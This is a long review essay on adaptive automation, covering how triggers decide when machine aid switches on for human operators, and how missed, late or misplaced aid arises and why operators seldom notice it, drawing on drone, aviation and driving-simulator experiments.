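# Unnoticed Failures of Adaptive Automation and Misplaced Trust in Imperfect Aid

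## What adaptive automation is and what it promises

Adaptive automation changes its level of help during a task based on measurements of the operator's state, the operator's performance or events in the task. Engineers and psychologists have worked on the idea since the 1970s, mostly for aircraft cockpits, air traffic control, military vehicles and power plants, where one person may supervise several automatic systems and the workload can change quickly.

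Suppose an operator supervises several reconnaissance drones from one screen. When a drone's camera picks up a possible target, the operator zooms in and chooses its type from a list. The operator also watches a map beside the camera view, pressing a key whenever an icon moves, and answers radio messages throughout. The software scores the key presses and takes over target recognition if the operator misses more than half of the moves. One afternoon the radio traffic doubles. The operator falls behind and leaves several messages unanswered, but still catches eleven of twenty moves, so the software stays off. The operator identifies every target by hand, and the mission ends without anyone pointing out an error. The designers wanted the software to help an overloaded operator, but it failed to do so here.

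This operator is fictional, but the rule comes from a real experiment. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe a simulated mission in which participants handled an aerial drone, a ground robot, incoming messages and a map. In one condition participants did everything by hand. In another, target recognition software ran regardless of their performance. In the adaptive condition, the software came on only if a participant caught fewer than 50 percent of the map changes. After the automation was introduced, participants in the adaptive condition caught more changes than those whose software ran regardless, and both groups did better than the people working by hand. The researchers were testing what happens when the aid comes on, and they report no cases where it failed to do so.

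### Fixed, adaptable and adaptive

Most automation is fixed, meaning that its designers decide once which jobs the machine does, and the division stays the same however busy the operator gets. An autopilot counts as fixed even though the pilot can switch it off. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a literature review for the US Army, call it static because its level of automation changes only when the pilot intervenes.

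Adaptable automation has several levels of help, and the operator chooses among them. In General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, for example, operators select manual operation, a semi-automatic mode in which the computer only advises, or automatic operation. Adaptive automation also has several levels, but the machine switches between them. It does this using a trigger, which consists of a rule and a set of measurements that determine when help starts and stops.

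Not everyone uses these terms this way. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, count an operator's command as a kind of trigger, which makes adaptable automation a type of adaptive automation. The narrower usage is better suited to studying unnoticed failures because it separates cases where the operator failed to ask for help from cases where the machine failed to detect the overload. In the second kind of case, the operator has left nothing undone and so has no particular moment to remember.

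O'Hara and Higgins are stricter about schedules. They do not count a system as adaptive if it takes over a task every ten minutes, because no measurement prompts the change and the system may hand work back just as the operator gets busy. Several experiments in the adaptive automation literature used such schedules, so readers have to check what triggered the changes before applying a result to a system that responds to measurements. O'Hara and Higgins are not quite consistent about this. They found only one experiment that directly tested whether adaptive automation helps people detect automation failures, by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy in 1996, and in one of its two adaptive conditions the monitoring task switched between the operator and the automation on a preset schedule.

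### The loop

An adaptive system works as a closed loop, like a thermostat. *Enhancing the effectiveness of human robot teaming with a closed loop system* (2019) applies this principle to robots that assist people. The system measures the operator's workload and selects robot behaviour to keep that workload near a moderate target.

The loop starts when the system records key presses, the number of aircraft in a sector, heartbeats, or the electrical activity of the brain. It then estimates how much help the operator needs. In the drone experiment the estimate was just a percentage. Making an estimate from bodily signals takes more work. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), Glenn Wilson describes a classifier, a program that learns from recordings of the same or similar operators in known mental states and then assigns live signals to one of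 those states.

Next the system compares the estimate with a threshold, which O'Hara and Higgins call the invoking threshold. This threshold is hard to choose because if the measure hovers around it, help may switch on and off every few seconds, and the switching itself disturbs the operator. Taylor and colleagues suggested in 2013 that a system should wait briefly to see whether the new state lasts, although any wait also delays help for an operator who needs it. O'Hara and Higgins found very little in the research on how to set the threshold.

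Finally, the system changes the help it gives. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993) distinguishes three ways to do this. The machine can take over a whole task, take over part of it, or change how the pilot does it, for example by accepting a spoken command instead of a manual control input.

The thermostat comparison makes adaptive automation sound a little more reliable than it is. A thermostat measures the temperature it controls, but no instrument measures the need for help, so every trigger relies on a proxy that can be wrong.

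### What can set off a change

*Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), written for the US Navy, describes four families of triggers for adaptive automation: critical events, measurements of the pilot's workload, physiological signals and models of the pilot. Later lists widen the workload family to performance in general and add combinations of triggers.

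Event triggers depend on the situation and ignore the operator's state. In one air defence design, all the aircraft's defensive measures turn on when a "pop-up" weapon delivery begins. Designers can write such rules in advance from military doctrine, but the rules cover only the events they anticipated. An operator who is struggling for some other reason gets no help.

Performance triggers are based on how well the operator is doing, as in the drone experiment. Some designs measure performance on a side task instead of the main one. In an air traffic simulation by Kaber and colleagues, participants monitored a gauge when they had time to spare from the aircraft. The automation turned on when they did this poorly and off when they did it well.

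Wilson argues for physiological triggers because a pilot in a highly automated cockpit mostly monitors, which leaves very little behaviour to score. He and Russell had people control four simulated drones while equipment recorded their brain, heart and eye activity. When the signals showed high load, the system slowed the targets down and gave faster access to messages about the vehicles' condition. Performance improved by 50 percent. O'Hara and Higgins point out that the comparison was with people who had no aid at all, so the improvement may have come entirely from the aid rather than from its timing.

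Models of the operator use what researchers know about people's capacities, strategies and intentions to predict when someone will need help. This approach can closely resemble a preset schedule. If the model predicts only that workload will be high at a certain point in the mission, every operator gets the same help at the same time, so Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo classify this switching as static automation.

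Some systems combine measures to try to make up for the weaknesses of each. In 2013, Li and colleagues tested a combination with a simulated robot arm, where help could change either when performance changed or when the operator asked. It generally gave better performance and lower workload than either trigger alone. By the narrower definition, this system is partly adaptive and partly adaptable.

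### Degree of automation

When a trigger fires, the degree of automation changes. Christopher Wickens, in Hancock and colleagues, defines this degree by how much authority the machine has and how late in the processing of information it acts. That processing is usually divided into four stages.

The drone simulation automates the information-acquisition stage by marking a possible target with a white square in the camera view. Software in a battlefield simulation by Rovira and colleagues supported the analysis stage by listing the possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with the distances between them, and left the choice to the participant. Another version supported the decision stage by naming the best pairing. A fault manager that Lorenz and colleagues tested in 2001 automated the action stage at its highest setting, carrying out its own remedy unless the operator overrode it within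 45 seconds.

A machine's authority can vary within a stage. In their Navy report, Parasuraman and colleagues cite a ten-level scale. At level 6 the machine displays what it is about to do and waits for the pilot's consent. At level 9 it acts alone, and the pilot can watch but not change anything. A system can also have high automation at one stage and low automation at another. The THAAD missile defence system uses a good deal of automation to gather information, analyse it and select a decision, but people keep control over carrying out the action. An adaptive system may therefore raise its degree of automation by taking more authority within a stage, by extending automation to a later stage, or both.

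### Workload, trust and situation awareness

Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task uses. It differs from task load, the amount of work that arrives, because the same work takes up more of some people's capacity than others'. Researchers measure workload by asking people to rate it, by recording signals such as heart rate and pupil size, or by giving people a second task to do at the same time and measuring how well they do it.

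Trust is the operator's judgement of how far the automation can be relied on. Researchers usually measure it by asking operators to rate their trust in a questionnaire. It differs from reliance, which is how the operator uses the automation. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the automation is, which assumes that the operator has noticed its failures.

Mica Endsley defines situation awareness as perceiving what is going on, understanding it and projecting what comes next. Experimenters test it by asking people questions in the middle of a task or by checking whether they notice changes on a display. A person can follow the battlefield well without knowing what the automation is doing, and O'Hara and Higgins complain that many studies do not make clear which kind of awareness they measured.

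### Why researchers proposed it

After the Second World War, engineers divided work between people and machines using lists of what each does better. Paul Fitts's 1951 list became the best known. Such lists fix the division permanently. Raja Parasuraman, in his part of Hancock and colleagues, traces the alternative, a division that can change, back to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider in 1960. Systematic work began with W. B. Rouse, who wrote about the idea in 1976 and 1988, calling it adaptive aiding. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* credits his 1988 paper and limits the principle to supporting people only when their performance is in jeopardy. Peter Hancock and Mark Chignell added the idea of shifting work based on physiological signals, which Hancock says he drew from the physiology of stress.

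The Navy then paid for experiments under the programme described in Morrison's 1993 report. Hancock and colleagues say the programme began in 1980, which is probably a mistake, because Morrison's report covers its third and fourth years. In their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged that design guidelines still rested mostly on "armchair" analysis.

Problems with fixed automation prompted the search for an alternative. Pilots monitored reliable systems poorly, lost track of what the aircraft was doing, and let their manual skills decay, which left them less able to take over when a system failed. Fixed automation also distributed workload badly, a flaw Earl Wiener called clumsy automation. His example was the flight management computer, which saves effort during quiet phases of flight but needs reprogramming in the last minutes of descent when air traffic control changes the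 runway.

In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that a higher degree of automation improved performance while the automation worked and worsened it when the automation failed. The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which killed 228 people, followed a similar course. The airspeed sensors failed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew never regained their understanding of the situation. Wickens does not think the trade-off in performance is inevitable and suggests that good displays and training can reduce it.

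Adaptive automation was meant to address these harms together. The machine would take over work in busy periods to prevent overload, and hand it back in quiet periods to keep operators practised, involved, and better able to notice a fault and recover from it.

Billings and Woods objected in 1994 that a machine that changes its own behaviour is harder to predict, so adaptive automation might reduce the awareness it is meant to improve. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo reply that several simulation studies suggest the opposite, but concede that nobody knows whether this would hold in practice.

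### How far the promise has held, and where the idea is in use

The better experiments vary when the help comes. In an air traffic study by Hilburn and colleagues, military controllers used a computer aid that worked out descent paths. Their workload, judged from pupil size and heart rate, benefited more when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was on all the time or only in light traffic. O'Hara and Higgins describe a better controlled design by Sebok and colleagues. One group got help with a tracking task when brain recordings showed rising workload. A second group got help at exactly the same times as the first, regardless of their own workload. The first group tracked better and reported less workload, which is hard to explain except by the timing of the help.

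Other results are mixed. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) is the journal version of the drone experiment. According to O'Hara and Higgins, workload in that study was lowest in the adaptive condition, but situation awareness did not differ significantly between adaptive and fixed help. Reinerman-Jones and colleagues found that the switching itself hurt performance when operators were already very busy. O'Hara and Higgins conclude that adaptive automation generally improves task performance, and they expect it to involve less workload than manual work but probably more than fixed automation. Much of the evidence comes from students in simulators.

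Outside the laboratory, systems that adapt without an operator's command are still uncommon. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, which adjusted its help to US Army helicopter pilots according to the mission, had passed simulator and flight tests by 1999. O'Hara and Higgins reported that, as of 2020, operators triggered all the adaptive systems in the nuclear industry, and they expected no other trigger soon. However, the reactor designer NuScale was planning a system that would silence alarms automatically after a reactor trip, which is effectively an event trigger. Researchers have also used driving simulators to test cars that warn a drifting driver or override a dangerous turn of the wheel. In December 2024, Vogl and colleagues wrote that current aircraft systems often rely on automation that the pilot selects by hand, and they treated adaptive automation as something for future aircraft.

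## When help does not come, or comes too late

An adaptive system with a faulty trigger can look just like one that works, because both leave the aid off for long stretches. The operator sees the same screen whether they are coping or a sensor has come loose. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a definition of failure that does not depend on what the operator noticed.

### What counts as a failure

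A missed aid is help that the system should have given, considering its purpose, but did not. A late aid begins too late to affect the outcome. An unneeded aid comes when the operator does not need it. All three are failures of the trigger. The aid itself can also fail even when the trigger works, as when target recognition software comes on at the right moment but labels a farm lorry as a tank. Fixed automation has no trigger, so all its failures are failures of the aid. A smoke alarm that stays silent in a burning house is therefore an aid failure, because the alarm was running and wrongly indicated that there was no fire.

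The words "by its own purpose" matter most when a rule works exactly as written. The overloaded drone operator, for example, stayed just above the 50 percent threshold and got no help. Nothing malfunctioned, but this was a missed aid because the software did not serve its purpose.

Adaptive automation is sometimes right to give no help. Under the principle in *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, a busy operator who is handling every aircraft should get no help, because performance is not in jeopardy. In a system meant to keep workload moderate, failing to help the same operator would be an error. Designers therefore have to write down the system's purpose before anyone can count its failures. They also have to judge the need for help by the situation at the time. An operator who met a deadline but had a one-in-three chance of missing it did need help.

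In *Adaptive automation: automatically (dis)engaging automation during visually distracted driving* (Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter, 2018), 31 people steered a simulated car at a constant 70 km/h and had to change a CD in a player beside the wheel six times during the drive. In one condition, automatic steering took over once an eye tracker had recorded 1.5 seconds without a look at the screen. This mostly worked. The median driver's largest departure from the lane centre was 1.67 metres, compared with 2.49 metres with no automatic steering. However, some drivers looked back and forth between the CD player and the road so often that they never went 1.5 seconds without looking at the screen, so the aid did not engage.

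The system failed to help those drivers if it was meant to steer for anyone busy with a CD, but it correctly left the steering to them if it was meant to steer only for drivers who had stopped watching the road. Cabrall and colleagues list the case among their algorithm's limits, so they seem to regard it as a miss.

Help can also arrive on time but point to the wrong object. Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues (2013) deliberately built this fault into an experiment in *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*. When their program predicted that a drone was about to fly into a hazard, a randomly chosen hazard flashed on the map. By the definitions above, the trigger worked and the aid failed, but the drone in danger got no more help than if nothing had flashed.

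### Noisy signals

An operator's bodily signals are ambiguous triggers for adaptive automation. Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, notes that the same signals can reflect workload, stress, fatigue, surprise, extra effort or a faulty sensor. Adding sensors does not always help, because head movement may disturb two instruments at once and make their readings agree for a reason unrelated to workload.

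Vogl also describes how a system can gradually stop detecting fatigue. Many detectors compare the operator with a personal baseline. If the system keeps updating this baseline as the operator tires, an exhausted operator can eventually register as normal and get no help.

Designers also have to decide what the system does when it has no signal. Cabrall and colleagues' eye tracker sometimes lost a driver's eyes, and their program counted each gap as looking away. Under that rule, lost data triggers steering aid the driver doesn't need. The aid did switch on for a few drivers between CD changes, but the researchers could not tell whether lost data or real glances caused it. If the program had counted gaps as looking at the road, lost data would have caused missed aids instead.

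A noisy signal does not by itself make an adaptive system fail. In the first experiment in *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, adaptive help reduced errors overall, but pairing a heart-rate trigger with an aid that changed only part of the task led to nearly 114 percent more errors than the other combinations. The problem was the pairing, because the heart-rate trigger did about as well as a performance trigger when the machine took over the whole task.

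### Thresholds set too high

A trigger also needs a threshold, and setting it to miss fewer hazards produces more false alarms. Zhou and Liao (2022), in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*, discuss software that flags hazards on building sites. Designers of such alarms usually set the threshold low, because a missed hazard can kill a worker and a false alarm does much less harm. Most alerts are therefore false, and people start to answer them late or ignore them.

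Designers of adaptive aids have a reason to set a high threshold for activation, because each activation changes the operator's task and a low threshold would change it often. But with a high threshold, the operator must be in serious trouble before the aid activates. A single threshold for everyone also treats people unequally. Someone who normally catches 95 percent of map changes can fall to 55 percent without getting help, while someone who normally catches 52 percent gets it after a slight dip.

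Combining two measures does not remove the trade-off between missed and unneeded aid. Letting either measure start the aid reduces misses but increases unneeded aid, and requiring both to agree has the opposite effect.

### Triggers that wait for performance to drop

A performance trigger turns on help only after performance has dropped and the software has scored enough events to detect the drop. Suppose a map changes ten times a minute, and the software scores the last twenty changes and turns on help when the operator has caught fewer than 50 percent of them. An operator who has been catching 90 percent becomes overloaded and starts catching 30 percent. Because the average still includes earlier successes, it falls below 50 percent only at the fourteenth change, 84 seconds after the overload began. By then the operator has missed about ten changes. An operator who works harder to keep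 the score up will delay the help further, perhaps indefinitely.

In some jobs, software cannot measure directly how well a person is performing. If an inspector watching camera pictures of a building site overlooks a hazard, the software cannot count the error because it has no record of where the hazards are. Zhou and Liao propose estimating performance from the brain's electrical activity instead. They prefer this to estimating workload because the link between mental state and success at spotting hazards is still unclear. To test the idea, they recorded brain signals from 70 construction workers who judged photographs of building sites as hazardous or safe, and analysed the recordings afterwards. A system that used this method to trigger help would have to make the estimate during the inspection.

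Another approach is to look for the causes of overload. The mechanism in *Adaptive automation based on air traffic controller decision making* aims to start support before workload rises by assessing the quality of a controller's decisions, because a poor decision now can make more work later. But the system then needs a standard for good decisions, and controllers with an unusual but sound plan might get help they don't need.

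### The wait and what it costs

Designers could shorten these delays by triggering the switch at the first sign of trouble, but they often add a wait because switching can itself hurt performance. Di Nocera and colleagues (2007) studied this effect in *Cognitive Aspects and Behavioral Effects of Transitions Between Levels of Automation*, using a simple task that combined seeing and moving. Changing the level of automation affected people's performance, which the researchers attribute to the effort of disengaging from one way of working and engaging with another. They observed no such effect while the level stayed the same, and in some circumstances people did better if it never changed.

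Di Nocera, Lorenz and Parasuraman found in 2005 that how much a switch hurt performance also depended on the person's workload at that moment. This complicates adaptive automation, which is supposed to switch when workload is high. O'Hara and Higgins add that frequent changes would probably leave operators unsure who is responsible for what.

Some evidence suggests that it helps to wait before reassigning tasks. Montgomery's *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* compared a rule that reassigned tasks at a fixed performance threshold with one that required performance to keep changing beyond it. The stricter rule gave better performance without heavy use of the automation, and there were signs of fewer mode errors, which are mistakes about which parts of the job the machine is doing. Performance on a secondary task fell slightly.

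*What to Automate* (Taylor, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with the best-documented wait for help. Sixty students drove a simulated ground robot along a route, clicked on armed people in its video feed and reported changes on a map. Easy periods, with about four map changes a minute, alternated with hard ones, with about ten. Half the students had an aid that sounded a tone whenever the map changed, and the other half had one that drove the robot.

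In the adaptive scenarios, each aid switched on or off three minutes after the demand changed. The map became hard at minute 3 and easy at minute 9, so the aid came on at minute 6 and went off at minute 12. The delay represented the time a system takes to detect a change and wait to confirm it. Taylor and colleagues deliberately made it longer than a real system might need.

Because of the delay, the aid was no more likely to be on when the students needed it than when they did not. Each adaptive scenario contained twelve hard minutes and twelve easy ones, and the aid was on for six of each. Students with the tone correctly reported 59.73 percent of map changes when it was always available and 50.31 percent in the adaptive scenarios.

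This does not show that adaptive automation is worse than constant aid, because the constant aid ran for twice as long and a script controlled the switching without measuring the operator. Students also spotted more of the threats in the video with adaptive help (75.28 percent) than with constant help (71.32 percent), and heart recordings suggested lower workload among those who had the tone.

The experiment also shows that help can fail by supporting the wrong task. The tone raised correct reports of map changes from 43.55 to 64.03 percent, but the driving aid raised them only from 44.37 to 47.80 percent, because driving had not become difficult. The robot drove itself as designed, so nobody watching it would have seen a fault.

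A three-minute wait is extreme, but a much shorter one can still make help late. In an invented example, an operator becomes overloaded 30 seconds before a deadline. The system needs 10 seconds of measurements to detect the overload and waits another 10 to confirm that it is lasting, which leaves 10 seconds. Engaging the aid takes 2 seconds, and the aid then needs 10 seconds to do its work, so it finishes 2 seconds after the deadline.

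Every component has worked as its designer intended, and testing them one at a time would reveal no fault. To meet the deadline, the trigger has to fire within 18 seconds of the start of the overload, and cutting the confirmation to 8 seconds would just be enough. If the overload had begun a minute before the deadline, the original system would have finished with 28 seconds to spare, so settings that are adequate in one situation can be useless in another. Help that comes too late may even do more harm than help that never comes, because the operator spends effort switching and gains nothing.

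If the aid only warns the operator, the budget must include the time the operator takes to look, decide and act.

### How many failures to expect

Even a fairly good detector regularly makes errors. Suppose, again for illustration, that the operator is overloaded in 12 of the 60 one-minute periods in an hour. The detector flags 80 percent of the overloaded periods (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 90 percent of the normal ones (its specificity). On average, it will fail to trigger aid in 2.4 of the 12 overloaded periods and trigger unneeded aid in 4.8 of the 48 normal ones. The table adds two variations.

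| Illustration | Missed aids per hour | Unneeded aids per hour | Share of activations that are unneeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 overloaded minutes, one reading per minute | 2.4 | 4.8 | 33% |
| 12 overloaded minutes, two readings must agree | 4.3 | 0.5 | 6% |
| 3 overloaded minutes, one reading per minute | 0.6 | 5.7 | 70% |

The middle row assumes that the system takes two readings each minute, with independent errors, and gives help only if both indicate overload. This simple confirmation step nearly eliminates unneeded help but almost doubles the number of times that needed help doesn't come. In the bottom row, overload is rare, so most activations are unneeded even though the detector is as good as before. This gives designers a reason to make the trigger stricter.

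The calculation also shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. In the top row, the detector classifies 88 percent of the minutes correctly. Requiring two readings to agree raises this to 92 percent, even though it leaves more overloaded operators without help. A detector that never fired would score 80 percent, because the operator is not overloaded for 48 of the 60 minutes.

Studies often report overall accuracy. Di Nocera and colleagues cite a laboratory study from 2000 in which Wilson, Lambert and Russell classified operators' states from brain, heart, eye and breathing signals, with an average accuracy of 82 to 86 percent. Di Nocera and colleagues call this fairly successful but not enough to ensure safety. To work out from such a figure how many times needed help would not have come, a reader must also know how common each state was and which errors the classifier made.

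### Cues in the wrong place, and cues at different times

Gartenberg and colleagues used a real trigger to test both the accuracy and the timing of help. In their simulation, one person supervised five drones flying in straight lines towards targets. The map showed 18 hazard areas, one of which jumped to a new position every four seconds, so a safe path could suddenly become dangerous. Participants steered around hazards by changing a drone's target or adding points to its route. When a drone reached its target, they searched a photograph for an object. The other drones kept flying during the search, but participants could not steer them.

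Every half second, a program estimated whether the participant would let a drone fly into a hazard. The estimate combined the time left before contact with two measurements of the participant's gaze, how long they had looked at the objects involved and how often they had looked at irrelevant ones. If the estimated probability of damage was high enough, the hazard flashed blue.

In the first experiment, the program flashed the correct hazard for one group. It ran the same way for the other group, but flashed one of the 18 hazards at random. The researchers analysed data from 22 of the 29 students, leaving out those with eye-tracking problems.

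The group with correct cues averaged 1.86 instances of damage, against 3.95 for the group with random cues. Participants with correct cues looked at the flashing hazard 60.55 percent of the time, against 25.21 percent with random cues. Once participants had looked at the endangered drone or the objects around it, they resolved the danger in 96.75 percent of cases with correct cues and 86.57 percent with random ones. Participants with correct cues looked at the real danger 88.83 percent of the time. Those with random cues still did so 82.73 percent of the time, so they were doing most of the watching themselves. The experiment had no group without cues, so it cannot show whether a misplaced cue is worse than none.

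Gartenberg and colleagues also sorted the failures by what the operator did. In a noticing error, the participant never looked at the endangered drone. In a time-out error, the participant looked too late to act. In a delay error, the participant looked early enough but turned to something else and did not deal with the danger in time. The proportions of these errors did not differ significantly between the two groups. The researchers had predicted this because the cues came at the same moments in both. But the analysis left out people who made no errors, and its statistics imply that only 18 participants remained, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

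The second experiment compared early and late cues, both on the correct hazard. The early cue flashed as soon as a drone's path crossed a hazard, on average 40.92 seconds before possible contact. The late cue, from the program that also tracked the participant's eyes, flashed 26.84 seconds before contact. Waiting for evidence about the operator delayed the cue by about 14 seconds. Fifty-two students took part, and the researchers analysed data from 45.

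Damage was less frequent with the early cue than with the late one (2.70 instances against 3.77), but the difference was not significant. People took longer to act after an early cue (7.31 seconds) than after a late one (5.50 seconds). They also looked at a cued danger and then turned to another problem more often with the early cue, 12.17 times on average compared with 5.32.

Delay errors made up a larger share of failures with the early cue. Noticing errors seemed to make up a larger share with the late cue, although the difference was not quite significant (p = .07). The share of time-out errors did not differ. Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that late cues suit complex jobs in which people forget what they meant to do, and that early cues suit simpler jobs that depend on noticing things. They also suggest giving more than one cue. The evidence for forgetting is indirect, because a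 participant who did not return to a drone may have planned badly or run out of time rather than forgotten.

The late cue was not usually a late aid in the sense defined above. Twenty-seven seconds is ample for an operator who looks up and acts within several seconds, but it might not be enough for one who is in the middle of searching a photograph. Whether help is late therefore depends partly on what the operator is doing when it arrives, which a trigger that measures only overload would not detect.

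### Whether a measurement justifies stepping in

Better sensors would remove some of these errors, but Vogl argues that they would not settle when a system should help. Each step from measurement to help needs its own evidence. A good recording of heart or brain activity does not establish that the operator is overloaded. Establishing overload does not show that anything will go wrong, because people often perform well under load. Even a sound forecast of trouble does not show that help would prevent it, because the forecast assumes that conditions stay the same, and help changes them.

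Vogl proposes a sequence of checks, and at each one the system can hold back if the evidence is too weak. In an invented example, a pilot is flying an instrument approach by hand while the system monitors the risk that the aircraft will drift off course. Head movement spoils the brain recording, so the system discards it. The pilot's other signals are moderately raised, but no more than a demanding approach would explain, and the flying is steady. The system forecasts a low risk and does nothing. Later the pilot's gaze narrows, the radio replies slow and the aircraft starts to wander. At that point Vogl would allow modest, reversible help that leaves the pilot in control.

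On this view, doing nothing can be a correct decision. But Vogl adds that if the system cannot make a reliable forecast, it has no evidence that the operator is safe. It should then gather more evidence, alert the operator that monitoring is impaired or fall back on an arrangement the designers have already tested.

Under this proposal, every check that withholds doubtful help will also withhold some help the operator needed, and any check that requires more data will take time. Vogl acknowledges that a forecast is of little use if it becomes reliable only after performance has deteriorated. The proposal is conceptual, and no experiment has yet shown that systems built this way perform better.

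It would be easier to judge the harm from missing or late help if detectors had known error rates in real work. Vogl describes progress, including an experiment that used brain signals to distinguish levels of workload during actual flight. But Vogl also cites a review of vigilance monitoring in air traffic control that found gaps in testing across different people and in the field, and a model of operators' trust that generalised poorly to new participants. There seem to be no published figures for the sensitivity and specificity of 2025 and 2026 detectors outside the laboratory, on people they were not trained on.

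A detector's average sensitivity can hide large differences between operators. A sensitivity of 80 percent could mean that every operator goes without help in one overloaded minute out of five, or that four operators always get help and a fifth never does, because that person's signals look unlike those in the training data. Designers can find out which by testing the detector on new people and reporting each person's results separately.

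## Why operators do not notice that help is missing

An operator whose aid never comes on could work for months without realizing that it has failed. To realize this, the operator must know that help did not come, that it should have come, and that its absence was a fault in the system. An operator can know one of these things without knowing the others.

The drone operator who caught eleven of twenty map changes did not get target recognition software as a result. Busy with radio messages, the operator might never have checked whether the software was on. If the operator did check and found it off, they might have assumed that the afternoon was not hard enough to need it. Even if they felt overloaded and wanted the software, they might have thought its absence was normal, because nobody had explained what was supposed to turn it on. In a way they would be correct, since the software followed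 its rule. To see a fault, they would also have to know that the designers meant the rule to detect overload.

To learn whether operators notice that help is missing, researchers would have to withhold adaptive help at known moments and then ask operators whether they had noticed. No published experiment appears to have done this, although researchers have deliberately degraded the triggers of adaptive systems and have asked people to report faults in automation.

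### The closest experiments

*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) tested a deliberately bad trigger for offering help. Thirty-two people, recruited through a university, answered general knowledge questions on a computer while a program estimated their overload from skin conductance and mouse movements. When either estimate passed a threshold, a pop-up offered help. Participants who accepted could select part of the question for a language model to explain.

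The threshold moved after every question. Under the ordinary rule, a wrong answer without help lowered it by four steps, which made the next offer of help more likely, and a right answer after the participant had declined help raised it by four. In another block of questions the researchers reversed every adjustment, and in a third they changed the threshold at random. After a calibration block, each participant completed all three blocks in random order. The researchers told participants that the program might occasionally offer help, but not what triggered an offer or how the blocks differed.

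After each of the 20 questions in a block, participants said whether they had needed help. The researchers counted missed aids by comparing these answers with the offers of help. The ratings in the table are estimates from their statistical model.

| | Ordinary rule | Reversed rule | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs for help that brought no offer | 21% | 44% | 43% |
| Questions where offer and need matched | 61% | 43% | 48% |
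| Offers per block | 14.0 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| Participants' average acceptance rate | 68% | 39% | 44% |
| Correct answers | 62% | 51% | 55% |
| Rating of own performance | 3.38 | 2.75 | 2.78 |
| Rating of own effort | 2.66 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Rating of the system's dependability | 3.60 | 3.10 | 3.32 |
| Rating of the system's efficiency | 3.91 | 3.52 | 3.67 |
| Rating of the system's benevolence | 3.75 | 3.08 | 3.41 |

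Neither the number of offers nor the time people took differed significantly between blocks. Under both altered rules, ratings were significantly worse and people gave significantly fewer correct answers than under the ordinary rule.

The 44 percent average had a standard deviation of 50 percentage points across participants, about as large as it can be for such an average, so nearly everyone must have had a rate close to zero or close to 100 percent. For about 14 of the 32 people, the program with the reversed rule offered little or no help on the questions where they wanted it. The rule explains this split, because each wrong answer without help made the next offer less likely.

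Participants rated the system as less dependable and less concerned with their interests, so they evidently noticed something. But they may have been reacting to the offers that did come, which they accepted less readily than under the ordinary rule, or blaming the program because they got fewer answers right. Missing offers were also unusually easy to notice in this study, because participants had nothing else to do, spent most of a minute on each question, could compare the program with other versions, and had to consider after every question whether they had needed help. None of the questionnaires asked whether the program had failed to offer help.

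An older experiment did ask people about faults, but in automation that was already running. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a second Navy report from that year, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 young adults three tasks at once. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges for abnormal readings, and switched pumps to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. For 18 of them, software took over one task for ten minutes at a time, between ten-minute periods of fully manual work. The software was slightly faulty, in that it let the target drift, reacted late to the gauges or turned pumps off late.

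The researchers asked participants to note any such deviations and report them after the block. They did not ask after every block because they did not want participants to start looking for faults. Participants reported 50 percent of the deviations in the tracking task, 40 percent in the gauge task and 25 percent in the fuel task.

Parasuraman and colleagues call this supervision adequate for tracking and gauges, which seems generous when half or more of the faults went unreported. Participants reported the late reactions less often than the drifts, as expected if lateness is hard to see. But only six people worked with each kind of automation, the tasks differed in other ways, and some participants may have noticed a fault and forgotten it by the end of the block.

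A preset schedule controlled the switching, so by the stricter definition this was not adaptive automation. The experiment also didn't include any missed aids. Its participants knew which task the software was doing and had been told to look for faults, which should have made the faults easier to notice. But they couldn't control the automated task and had two others to attend to, whereas an operator whose aid has not come on is doing the work and watching it closely. The figures therefore don't give even a rough estimate of how often people would notice a missed aid.

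### Three premises

Without a direct test, the main reason to expect that operators overlook missed aids is an argument from how triggers work. It runs as follows:

1. When an aid fails to come on, nothing on the operator's display changes.
2. The operator can therefore notice the failure only by knowing the trigger's rule and its current reading.
3. The operator most in need of help is overloaded, and has the least attention to spare for working this out.

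If all three hold, most missed aids will go unnoticed. Each of them holds for some systems and fails for others.

### Nothing changes on the display

A false alarm is easy to notice because people look for the fire and don't find one. In the drone experiment by Gartenberg and colleagues, participants whose cues flashed on random hazards looked at the cues less than half as often as participants with correct cues. They could find out that the cues were poor without being told, because each cue gave them something to check. Missing help is harder to notice because operators get no cue to check.

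Whether people notice that help is missing depends heavily on who is responsible for requesting it. A user who speaks a voice assistant's wake word knows that the device should respond, and notices at once when it doesn't. According to *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (2023), missed triggers were among the failures that most damaged people's confidence in the assistant, while spurious activations were among the least damaging. An adaptive aid is meant to start without a request from the operator, who therefore doesn't know when help was due.

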